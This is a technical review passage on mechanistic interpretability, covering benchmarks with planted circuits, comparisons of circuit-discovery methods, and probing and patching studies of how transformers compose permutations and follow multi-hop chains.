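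In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any component in the circuit changed the output every time. Swapping a component outside the circuit usually had no effect and never changed more than 9 percent of outputs. The researchers ran the same test on GPT-2 Small, using the circuit that earlier work had found by hand for naming the indirect object of a sentence. Swapping a component in that circuit changed 2.8 percent of outputs on average, compared with 0.9 percent for a component outside it. Swapping the first layer's MLP, which the manual study had not examined and the circuit doesn't include, changed 99.9 percent. A discovery method that flagged this MLP would be marked wrong if scored against the manual circuit, so planted circuits make a fairer test.

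The remaining model has a planted version of that same circuit, in which each step after the first depends on the one before it. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One component detects the repeated name, the next passes on which name it was, and the last raises the scores of all the other names. The researchers gave each step a whole layer of the six-layer transformer.

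Most of the other circuits are too small to contain much of a chain. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled every component in 84 of the program-based circuits for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They counted 163 components, with 1 to 10 per circuit and an average of 1.94. Dozens of the tasks only apply a function, such as a square root or a sine, to each number separately. A circuit with a single component has no chain to find, so good results on this benchmark are weak evidence that a method recognises serial computation.

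### How natural the models are, and where they leak

*InterpBench* compares the planted models with Tracr models and with ordinary transformers, which were trained only on the right answers. For the task of counting x's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between weight histograms was 0.16 for the planted and ordinary models and 6.87 for the Tracr and ordinary models. ACDC was also run on all three kinds of model, and every component it rejected was replaced with its average activation. The resulting accuracies at different thresholds correlated at 0.80 between planted and ordinary models, and at 0.57 between Tracr and ordinary models.

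These checks show that the weights look ordinary and that one discovery method behaves similarly on planted and ordinary models. They can't show that ordinary training would have produced the planted circuit. The architecture also differs from that of a language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the planted models follow Tracr in omitting the normalisation layers that typical transformers have before every component.

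Components outside a planted circuit can affect the model's output when researchers replace their activations in ways that the training didn't cover. Replacing a single component's activations with their average still had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes had a large effect. In the bracket task, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75 percent of the outputs, and zeroing at least one component changed all of them. In the model that counts x's, the largest effect was 43 percent.

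Constant contributions probably explain much of this, because replacing an activation with its average preserves a constant, while replacing it with zero removes it. As this explanation predicts, most of the leaking components had small activations that barely varied. A few did not fit, and the researchers left their role unexplained. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many in the field consider zeroing unreliable.

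A harder test, which faithfulness scores also use, is to replace everything outside the circuit at once. With average activations as the replacements, the 14 main models that output categories kept between 63 and 100 percent accuracy. The two that output numbers did worse. The bracket model stayed within 0.05 of its original output 52.5 percent of the time, and the model that counts x's never did. Even within 0.1, the counting model succeeded only 29 percent of the time, which is poor for an output between 0 and 1. The researchers argue that replacing so many activations together may push the model into states it never normally enters. Backup components could also explain the errors, since the training of these 16 models never swapped two spare components together. In either case, a method that looks for the most faithful circuit in such a model may be right to include more than the planted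 one.

### Comparing discovery methods

The researchers ran ACDC and four other discovery methods on the 16 main models. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the components, or in another version over the connections, that preserves the behaviour while keeping as few of them as possible. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running a separate intervention for each connection and estimates the effect from gradients:

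effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the loss

This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) drops that assumption by averaging the gradient over several points between them.

The researchers scored each method on each model by its edge (connection) AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the Tracr tests. They then compared ACDC with each of the other methods. The effect size in this table is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other method, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and values above 0.71 count as large.

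| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat component-level subnetwork probing, although the two had seemed about equally good in earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues on a handful of circuits. Its advantage over connection-level subnetwork probing was statistically significant but below the threshold for a small effect. There was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG.

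This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. They found that the planted models had very small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until every swap gave the right result. If the loss is flat near the clean activation and rises steeply only further away, the EAP estimate is close to zero even for a connection that matters. Subnetwork probing also learns from gradients, so small gradients could have worsened its results too. EAP-IG, which takes gradients further along the path from the clean activation, did well. Ordinary models may not have such flat regions, so EAP's poor result here is weak evidence against using it on them.

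Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on a partly different set of 16 models and got a different order. When they drew each curve from every available threshold, ACDC had the highest median AUROC at 0.979, just ahead of EAP-IG at 0.975. EAP reached 0.960, far above the two versions of subnetwork probing, at 0.855 and 0.848. When they drew the curves from only ten circuit sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median. ACDC and EAP-IG score well in both studies, but the order of the weaker methods depends on the test models and the scoring.

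### Building on the benchmark

The ten sizes come from MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that was also used in the BlackboxNLP contest. MIB's procedure is to extract circuits that keep between 0.1 and 100 percent of the connections and measure the faithfulness of each one. The area under the faithfulness curve is larger for methods whose small circuits already reproduce the model's behaviour, and a second score measures how far the curve strays from perfect faithfulness. Neither score requires a known circuit, so both work on real language models. But good scores do not guarantee that a method has found the true circuit. In the rerun by Tan and colleagues, connection-level subnetwork probing came second of all methods on both scores, yet when its circuits were no larger than the planted one, they contained fewer than half of the true connections.

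Adding models to the benchmark has been difficult. Tan and colleagues applied the strict training to 30 more TracrBench programs. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program didn't compile in time, which left 8 usable models. They also found that one of the released models was defective and that 48 others had the same circuits as 8 models they kept. The 86 models therefore provide far fewer than 86 independent tests, and a method that suits one common circuit could gain a large advantage.

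Each of these models has a single circuit, while a language model has many circuits that share the same components. A follow-up project trained transformers in which several small tasks share an MLP, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of the input identifies the task. The project ended before a planned test of whether sparse autoencoders could separate the tasks.

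Khan and colleagues turned the benchmark into AgenticInterpBench, which tests how well language-model agents can explain a circuit. They gave the agents a circuit and example inputs and outputs. The agents had to assign each component one of five roles, such as combining information across positions or marking whether a condition holds, and work out what task the circuit performs. The best agent got 79 percent of the roles right, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common role. A different model was best at identifying the task, with a score of 83 percent.

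The stronger agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses but tested them poorly, with incomplete plans or code that failed to run. The agents' models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better. The agents also described how information flows from one component to the next, the part of an explanation that would distinguish a chain from parallel routes. Khan and colleagues used these descriptions only as an intermediate step and did not score them.

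### When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

When a model has no planted circuit, researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the more faithful circuit is the better one. It uses ten *InterpBench* models and four published circuits from pretrained language models, and compares only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit can easily preserve more behaviour.

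They measured two things for each circuit S. Faithfulness, F(S), is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's, averaged over 100 validation prompts. Behaviour, Q(S), is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. (For the year-completion task, it is how often the year is late enough.) To measure Q, they always replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. For F, they tried these activations, averages and zeros. The faithfulness score misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W when

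Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B).

They first made candidates by swapping some parts of a known circuit for others, without running any discovery method. When they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of candidate pairs for the published circuits and 0.7 to 16.3 percent for the planted ones. Replacing activations with zeros often made the score much less reliable. For year completion, the misranking rate rose from 4.4 to 53.4 percent.

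They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method had produced. These are the misranking rates with activations from other prompts:

| Discovery method | Published language-model circuits | Planted circuits |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 13.2% | 16.2% |

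Most of these errors were small. In the published circuits, the preferred candidate was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three different replacements, so one point is about three answers in 300, and chance differences between the two sets of prompts could explain some of these errors. F and Q can also disagree harmlessly, because F compares whole distributions and Q compares only the chosen answers. But some errors were serious. In 333 of the 2,879 misrankings among edited versions of the published circuits, the preferred candidate was worse by at least five points.

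Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still run normally, but they receive replaced signals from everything outside it, and a circuit may score well because it works well with those signals. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and then on the other prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of signals, typically the excluded inputs to a single component, was enough.

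The replaced signals clearly affect the ranking, but they may not be mere context. If restoring one input is enough to correct the ranking, that input may be a missing step of the computation, and restoring it would then repair an incomplete circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute itself. They also note that Q measures behaviour, so a misranking doesn't prove that the preferred circuit has the wrong mechanism.

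In this study, the planted circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 100 percent of answers when activations everywhere else were replaced with those from other prompts. All ten models belong to the later batch, for which the researchers swapped several spare components at once. That stronger penalty may have reduced the leaks, but activations from other prompts are also a gentler replacement than averages or zeros.

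Even a reliable score could leave several circuits to choose from. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from transformers that predict the next step of simple logical proofs. Ordinary and sparse versions seemed to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The apparent overlap came largely from the fixed rule, so it was poor evidence that the two versions used the same mechanism.

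### Why edge scores can miss a broken chain

With a planted circuit, researchers can compare connections directly instead of using the faithfulness score. But an edge AUROC doesn't measure how the connections fit together. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose the planted circuit is a chain of 4 connections among 100 candidates, so 96 candidates are false. A discovery method ranks three of the true connections above everything else and puts the fourth below 10 false ones. The AUROC is the share of true–false pairs that the method orders correctly. Each of the first three connections beats all 96 false ones, and the fourth beats 86:

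AUROC = (3 × 96 + 86) / (4 × 96) = 374 / 384 ≈ 0.974

Despite this apparently excellent result, a circuit made of the top 4 connections contains three true ones and a false one, so the chain is broken. If the missing connection is the second, the result of the first step never reaches the third. The researcher would have to keep 14 connections to recover the whole chain, and 10 of them would be false.

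Suppose instead that the four true connections run side by side from the input to the output, each adding a little evidence. The same ranking gives the same AUROC of 0.974, but the top-4 circuit still has three of its four contributions and may work almost as well. AUROC therefore does not distinguish a four-step computation, where the error is fatal, from a one-step computation, where it is minor. A false connection between two components that work in parallel makes the recovered circuit look like a chain.

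Tan and colleagues found the same gap between ranking and recovery in real runs. The planted circuits in their test set contained a median of 5.7 percent of the model's connections. The table gives each method's median AUROC over all thresholds, then its median precision and recall when its circuit was limited to the size of the planted one. Precision is the share of reported connections that are true, and recall is the share of true connections that the method reported.

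| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Even the methods with nearly perfect AUROCs missed about four in ten of the true connections at this size. A method that found each connection independently with probability 0.583 would recover a whole four-link chain only about 12 percent of the time (0.583⁴). This is a rough estimate, since real errors are unlikely to be independent, but long chains are much harder to recover whole than one would expect from the AUROCs.

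The list of connections in a planted circuit can also be incomplete. When Geng and colleagues kept only the listed connections, they sometimes lost part of the circuit's computation. To reproduce it, they had to keep every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit, which in one model raised the number of connections from 30 to 587. Training had fixed which components matter and what they hold, but their results could still travel through connections that the program never used.

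## Composing permutations: predicted signatures for four algorithms

Researchers can predict the signature of each candidate algorithm even when nobody has planted a mechanism in the model. Li and colleagues did this for four ways of composing a sequence of permutations, then looked for those signatures in trained language models. Their study is probably the clearest attempt to predict how serial and parallel computation should differ under probing and patching.

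### The task

A permutation reorders a fixed set of objects. The permutation 42315, for example, swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others in place, so ABCDE becomes DBCAE. Applying 12534 next moves the object in third place to fifth, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, which gives DBAEC. The model reads permutations a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and after each one it must output the current state, sₜ = a₀a₁…aₜ. Li and colleagues used S3, the 6 permutations of three objects, and S5, the 120 permutations of five. S3 has the same structure as the triangle symmetries in Long's experiment.

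One part of the answer, the parity of the current state, is easy to compute. Every permutation can be written as a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same for every such series. The permutation 42315 is a single swap and therefore odd, 12534 takes two swaps and is even, and composing them gives an odd permutation. To find the parity of the current state, a model only has to count the odd permutations so far, in any order. Knowing the parity narrows S3 from six possible states to three, and S5 from 120 to 60.

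To make the corrupted input for patching, Li and colleagues changed only the first permutation of a sequence. They then restored the clean activations in layer l at all positions up to t at once, which they call prefix patching. If a short prefix is enough to restore the answer, the information about the first permutation is still near the start of the sequence, whereas needing a long prefix means it has moved to later positions.

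### Four algorithms and their signatures

Write h(t, l) for what position t holds after layer l. All four algorithms start from h(t, 0) = aₜ.

The sequential algorithm composes one permutation per layer. Position t keeps aₜ until layer t, when it combines the finished state of its left neighbour with its own permutation:

h(t, t) = h(t−1, t−1) · h(t, t−1) = sₜ₋₁ · aₜ = sₜ

The parallel algorithm computes the result at every position in a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length. S3 allows this because each of its permutations is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, with or without a swap. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) shows how two small machines can track these permutations. One records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and the other adds up the rotations, reversing their direction whenever that number is odd. For the sequence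 rotate, swap, rotate, rotate, the signed sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the total rotation is one place back and the number of swaps is odd. A transformer could first count swaps to find the direction of each rotation, then add the signed rotations and take the remainder after division by 3. Both steps only require counting, which a few layers can do at any sequence length.

The associative algorithm is a scan. In layer l, each position combines its own product with the one 2ˡ⁻¹ places to its left:

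h(t, l) = h(t−2ˡ⁻¹, l−1) · h(t, l−1)

After layer l, a position holds the product of the last 2ˡ permutations, or of all of them if there are fewer. It finishes at layer log₂(t+1), rounded up. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the rounding, which matters unless t + 1 is a power of two.)

The parity-associative algorithm splits the state into its parity and the remaining information needed to identify it, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement. The model computes the parity in a few early layers by counting, and it computes the complement with a scan. The parity count is a heuristic that gives only part of the answer, and the scan is a structured algorithm that supplies the rest.

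The table gives the signature of each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the answer | Positions where a probe finds the state | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Grow by one per layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays flat |
| Parallel | The first position, then suddenly the whole sequence | All, after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
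| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Double with each layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | Doubles if both inputs lead to the same parity; otherwise like the parallel case | Double with each layer | Perfect after a few early layers |

The parity-associative algorithm has two patching patterns because the last position stores the parity early. If the clean answer is even and the corrupted one is odd, clean activations at earlier positions can no longer correct the parity once the last position holds "odd", although they can still correct the complement. If both answers have the same parity, the parity needs no correction, and the pattern depends only on the scan. Averaging over all pairs of inputs therefore produces a middle region where patching restores the answer about halfway.

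### An eight-position example

The sequential and associative rules are easiest to compare on a short input. With eight permutations, a₀ to a₇, they give the following:

| After layer | Finished states, sequential | Finished states, associative | Last position, sequential | Last position, associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | a₇ | a₇ |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | a₇ | a₆a₇ |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | a₇ | a₄a₅a₆a₇ |
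| 3 | 4 | 8 | a₇ | s₇ |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | s₇ | s₇ |

After each layer, the number of finished states equals the length of the shortest prefix that restores the final answer. In the associative algorithm, information about a₀ moves from position 0 to positions 1, 3 and then 7. In the sequential algorithm, it moves from position 0 to positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. State probes and prefix patching therefore give identical results for the two algorithms after layers 0 and 1, and results that differ by one position after layer 2.

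Longer sequences do not make the early layers more informative. With 100 positions, the sequential algorithm has finished 4 positions after layer 3, and the associative algorithm has finished 8. On S3, a probe would also guess one in six of the unfinished states correctly, so it would score 20 percent on the sequential algorithm and about 23 percent on the associative one. Imperfect probes and models could easily obscure that difference. By layer 6, the algorithms have finished 7 and 64 positions, so they are easy to tell apart.

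Two other measurements would separate them sooner. A probe for the partial product a₆a₇ at the last position should succeed after layer 1 in the associative algorithm and fail in the sequential one. Deleting single positions after layer 2 should also separate them. At that point the associative algorithm needs only positions 3 and 7 to finish the last state, while the sequential algorithm still needs every position from 2 to 7, whose permutations it has not yet used.

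### Two clusters of trained models

Li and colleagues generated a million unique sequences of 100 permutations for each group and used 90 percent of them for training. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text, to predict the state after every permutation. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, both from pretrained weights and from scratch, with up to 12 different orderings of the data.

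The models fell into two clusters, one showing the associative signature under patching and the other the parity-associative signature. Both clusters appeared on S3 and on S5, and sometimes two models in different clusters differed only in the order of their training data. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel one.

Probing agreed with patching in every case. The number of states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth in all models, so the parity probe was needed to distinguish parity-associative models from associative ones. In parity-associative models, the parity probe succeeded from early layers onwards. On S3, a state probe at about the second layer gave the correct answer a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity is encoded there. In associative models, the parity probe succeeded only at the final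 layer or not at all.

As with the compiled counting program, a linear probe for parity can fail even when the activations determine the parity. In some associative models, the parity probe failed even at the final layer, where a probe could read the exact state, because no flat boundary separated the even and odd states.

Patching gives better evidence of whether a model computes the parity separately. Li and colleagues grouped pairs of inputs by whether their parities matched. Associative models showed the same exponential pattern in both groups, while parity-associative models showed it only for pairs with the same parity. For pairs with opposite parity, the parity-associative models showed a roughly parallel pattern, and the parity seemed to form at around layers 3 to 5.

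They also set single positions to zero. Almost every position mattered in early layers, and the important positions were spaced further and further apart in later layers, as expected from a scan. In the sequential algorithm, every permutation that the chain has not yet reached would still matter, so the gaps would not appear. These results are probably the strongest evidence in the study for some form of hierarchical combination.

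Testing the models on sequences of different lengths gave evidence that did not depend on reading activations. The models were almost perfect up to about their training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full state did. In associative models, the parity and the full state failed at the same length, which was generally greater than in parity-associative models.

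Attention patterns also differed. Li and colleagues looked for parity heads, which attend more to odd permutations than to even ones, as a head that counts odd permutations would. They scored each head by the percentage of sequence lengths at which this difference was statistically significant. On S3, the best head scored 90.1 percent in a parity-associative model and 3.3 percent in an associative one. On S5, the best scores were 83.6 and 5.9 percent.

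In associative models, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree that covered wider stretches of the input in later layers. The tree is weaker evidence than the head scores because the way the researchers selected links could make many attention patterns look somewhat like a tree. They kept only links with a weight above 0.95 that also ranked among the strongest at both ends, and drew only those that led to the final position. Even after this filtering, some links crossed or were redundant, perhaps because several trees overlapped.

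### Training that changes the mechanism

Early in training, associative models improved on parity and state together, whereas parity-associative models learned the parity for the whole sequence before they learned the state. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and towards the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

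Li and colleagues could also push models towards either algorithm. When they first trained a model to predict only the parity, it went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm. An extra training loss that made an early layer encode parity had the same effect. To push models towards the associative algorithm, they first trained them to predict the next token in artificial documents, in which S3 permutations served as words and each document favoured certain topics. Models trained from scratch in this way always learned the associative algorithm. Documents of uniformly random permutations did not have this effect.

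Starting with short sequences made no obvious difference. Of five GPT-2 models trained on 10, then 25, 50 and 100 permutations, two became associative and three parity-associative. After the 25-permutation stage, all five were perfect on both parity and state, so accuracy on short inputs would not have distinguished the two groups. Their accuracy differed only at the next stage, when the associative models could already handle 50 permutations and the others could not.

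The parity training is the study's closest approach to a test with a known answer, because a model that has just learned to predict parity very probably computes it. The classification came out as expected. But the researchers classified these models by how well they handled different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching signatures to emerge. The result therefore supports the behavioural test more directly than it supports probing or patching.

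### Which groups allow a shallow solution

Circuit complexity can show which algorithms are possible for a given group. The relevant classes are TC⁰, whose circuits have constant depth and gates that can count, and NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Both limit circuits to a polynomial number of gates. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers expect NC¹ to contain problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

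The important distinction is between solvable and non-solvable groups. A group is solvable if it can be broken down in stages into parts where the order of composition doesn't matter. S3 is solvable because it breaks down into parity and rotations. S5 is not solvable because it breaks down into parity and A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, where order matters and which can't be broken down further. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* explains that composing elements of A5 or S5 is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a result that goes back to a theorem by David Barrington. If constant-depth circuits could compose these elements for sequences of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

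Liu and colleagues apply this to transformers. A constant number of layers is enough for solvable groups, but not for non-solvable ones unless the two classes are equal. The argument assumes that width grows at most polynomially with input length and that numbers have about log n bits. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that the limits depend heavily on precision. If the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow, a fixed-depth transformer can't even compute parity, and the proof needs no unproved conjecture. With log n bits, and under a slightly stronger version of the usual conjecture, they show that constant-depth circuits do no better than guessing on long random sequences from A5.

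These limits have little bearing on sequences of 100 permutations. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) makes this point about S5 and cautions that the bound does not establish why a model makes errors on finite inputs. Trained models also do not follow the dividing line closely. The table shows how many layers Liu and colleagues needed for the best of 20 training runs to reach 99 percent accuracy on sequences of length 100.

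| Group | Elements | Constant depth possible in theory | Layers needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | Yes | 5 or fewer |
| A4 (even permutations of four objects) | 12 | Yes | 10 |
| S4 | 24 | Yes | 13 |
| A5 | 60 | Only if TC⁰ = NC¹ | 7 |
| S5 | 120 | Only if TC⁰ = NC¹ | 13 |

The solvable group S4 needed as many layers as S5, and A4 needed more than A5. Liu and colleagues warn that larger groups also provide more informative training labels, which may explain the second result. But in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, which compared groups with 60 elements each, transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on both A5 and A4 × Z5, a solvable group that combines A4 with addition modulo 5. Transformers may be unable to express the shallow solution, or training may rarely find it.

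He and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. At length 128, their transformers scored only about 1/4 on A4 × Z5. A model would get that score by computing the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order, which narrows 60 elements to 4, and guessing among those 4. The models had learned to count but had not found the rest of the shallow solution.

Even if a group requires depth, that doesn't identify the algorithm, because a chain and a scan both get deeper as the input gets longer. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) constructs several networks for the same task: a recurrent one that composes the elements one at a time, a deep feedforward one that combines them in pairs, and a two-layer one whose width has to grow like 2ᵏ for k elements. These constructions show what the networks can do, but not which solution training finds.

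### How much a matching signature proves

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a matching signature doesn't prove that a model runs the algorithm, though a mismatch can rule the algorithm out. The absence of sequential models is less informative than it seems, because the sequential algorithm composes one permutation per layer and so needs 99 layers to finish all 100 states. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and could finish at most the first 13 states, so a 12-layer model that was accurate on the whole sequence could not have been running the algorithm as defined. Larger GPT-2 and Pythia models also have far fewer than 99 layers. The experiments therefore never tested whether the methods would recognise a sequential model. They also don't show that transformers avoid serial computation when they have enough layers. Long's model A, which had eight layers for six items from the same group, went through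 its running results in order.

Given the complexity results, it is also unsurprising that no S5 models were fully parallel. The same result on S3 is informative, because a constant-depth solution exists and the models did not learn it. The patching method could probably have detected such a solution, since it found a parallel pattern for the parity part of the parity-associative models.

A more general weakness of prefix patching is that it tracks when information moves between positions, which may not be when the model uses it. Suppose each position copies all the earlier permutations into its own residual stream in layer 1, then composes them one at a time in the MLPs of later layers. This algorithm would be serial, but after layer 1 only the full prefix would restore the answer, so patching would produce the parallel signature. A state probe would reveal the difference, because the number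 of finished states would still grow by one per layer. Agreement between probing and patching is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone.

An exponential pattern also does not determine the details of the scan. He and colleagues measured how many A5 elements small transformers could track in one pass. The table compares their results with what two of the algorithms would allow.

| Layers | One element per layer | Scan in pairs | Measured on A5 |
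|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | About 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | About 30 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | About 110 |

The eight-layer result is a weak test of the scan, because the longest inputs had only 128 elements. But models with two and four layers tracked more elements than a scan in pairs allows, so they must have combined more than two items in some layers or used another method. *T^2MLR* (2026) describes the scan as the shallowest known learnable solution for S5, with log₂(n) layers, rounded up, for n elements. By that formula, eight elements would take three layers, so the two-layer result on A5 suggests that trained models can sometimes use fewer. A scan in threes would also produce an exponential signature, and it would be hard to distinguish from a scan in pairs using probes for the state.

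Li and colleagues probed for the finished state and its parity, but not for partial products such as a₄a₅a₆a₇ at position 7 after layer 2, which are the most distinctive prediction of the associative algorithm. Finding these products would show that the model stores the intermediate results of a pairwise scan, and patching them could show whether the model uses them.

Li and colleagues' models also may not use one scan for all lengths. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained to compose S5 permutations seem to learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. Those transformers were trained to output only the final product, while Li and colleagues trained theirs on every intermediate state, which may encourage a solution shared across lengths. But if their models also learned separate solutions, an average over positions could resemble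 a single scan.

A further problem is that Li and colleagues may have devised the parity-associative algorithm after seeing the patching results. They knew of no earlier proposal for it, and they introduce it as useful for understanding what real models do. If they did devise it afterwards, its signature describes those results rather than predicting them, and the later evidence from parity heads and length generalisation is more convincing than the original match. They also don't establish how a model composes the parity complements. Different training runs seemed to represent these differently, and the researchers suspect that the mechanism may rely on heuristics or memorisation.

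Li and colleagues did not test probing and patching on models whose algorithm is known independently. Researchers could do this by compiling a chain and a scan for S3 into transformers with the same number of layers, then checking whether both methods return the predicted signatures. Long's model A can't fully replace this test, because Long identified its algorithm with the logit lens and by zeroing activations, which are closely related to probing and patching.

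## Following a chain of hops in looped and ordinary transformers

Li and colleagues found signs of associative scans in models that had too few layers to run the sequential algorithm. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models with enough depth for either kind of computation. The task is to follow a chain of at most 15 hops, with a known correct node at every hop, and the deepest models have 32 layers. Some of the models run the same block of layers repeatedly, which might push them towards working step by step. Sesodia and colleagues examined these models with probes, the logit lens and activation patching, and the results did not always agree.

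### A walk around a cycle

Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order. A query then gives a start node and a number of hops H, from 1 to 15, and the model has to output the node at the end of the walk. In one example, the start node is 3, H is 4, and the walk passes through the intermediate nodes 11, 6 and 2 to reach the answer, 9. The intermediate nodes are never training targets.

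A serial algorithm follows one edge at a time. In pointer doubling, a parallel alternative, every node starts with the node one hop ahead, then finds the nodes two, four and eight hops ahead, each time by joining two jumps of the previous length. A walk of six hops then takes one jump of four and one of two. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved for a similar task that a transformer can follow k hops with log₂(k) + 2 layers, rounded down.

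Sesodia and colleagues compared looped transformers with ordinary ones, which they call untied. A looped transformer passes its residual stream through the same block several times. Their 4 × 8 model, for example, runs a four-layer block eight times. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer. The 4 × 8 model and the ordinary 32-layer model do the same number of layer computations, but the looped one has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one has 25.7 million. The comparison is imperfect because the looped model also receives a learned vector that marks each iteration, and some of its weights start at zero.

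The table shows how many of five training runs, each with a different random seed, solved every hop length.

| Training | Looped 4 × 8 | Ordinary 32-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate 0.001, with extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24 | – | 2 |

The ordinary model can represent a solution, but it learns one under fewer training settings than the looped model. Only its successful runs can show whether it solves the task the same way.

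### Where the hops become readable

Sesodia and colleagues trained a linear probe for every hop at every layer, always at the position just before the answer. They counted a node as readable from the first layer where the probe's selectivity reached 0.5. These are the layers for walks of four hops:

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
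| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Ordinary with extra losses, run 1 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| Ordinary with extra losses, run 2 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The models in the first six rows share a learning rate of 0.0003. In the looped model, the nodes appear in order and several layers apart, which Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In the ordinary model, nearly all of them appear in the last eight layers, and in run 1 they all appear between layers 26 and 30. The extra losses, which train intermediate layers to predict the output, also give the ordinary model a staircase, but an uneven one.

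The number of hops a looped model makes per iteration depends on how many iterations it has. On walks of eight hops, a two-layer block with 16 iterations made about one hop per iteration in two of three runs. The 4 × 8 model also averaged about one, although it took two iterations to make the first hop and later made two hops in one iteration. An eight-layer block with four iterations made several hops per iteration. In the third run of the 16-iteration model, hops 2 to 7 never became readable, although the model answered 99 percent of queries correctly. Either this model skips those nodes, or it stores them in a way that a linear probe can't read.

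Several controls support the staircase. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 19 percent accuracy, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. Probes on an untrained looped network stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance, so the nodes only become readable through training.

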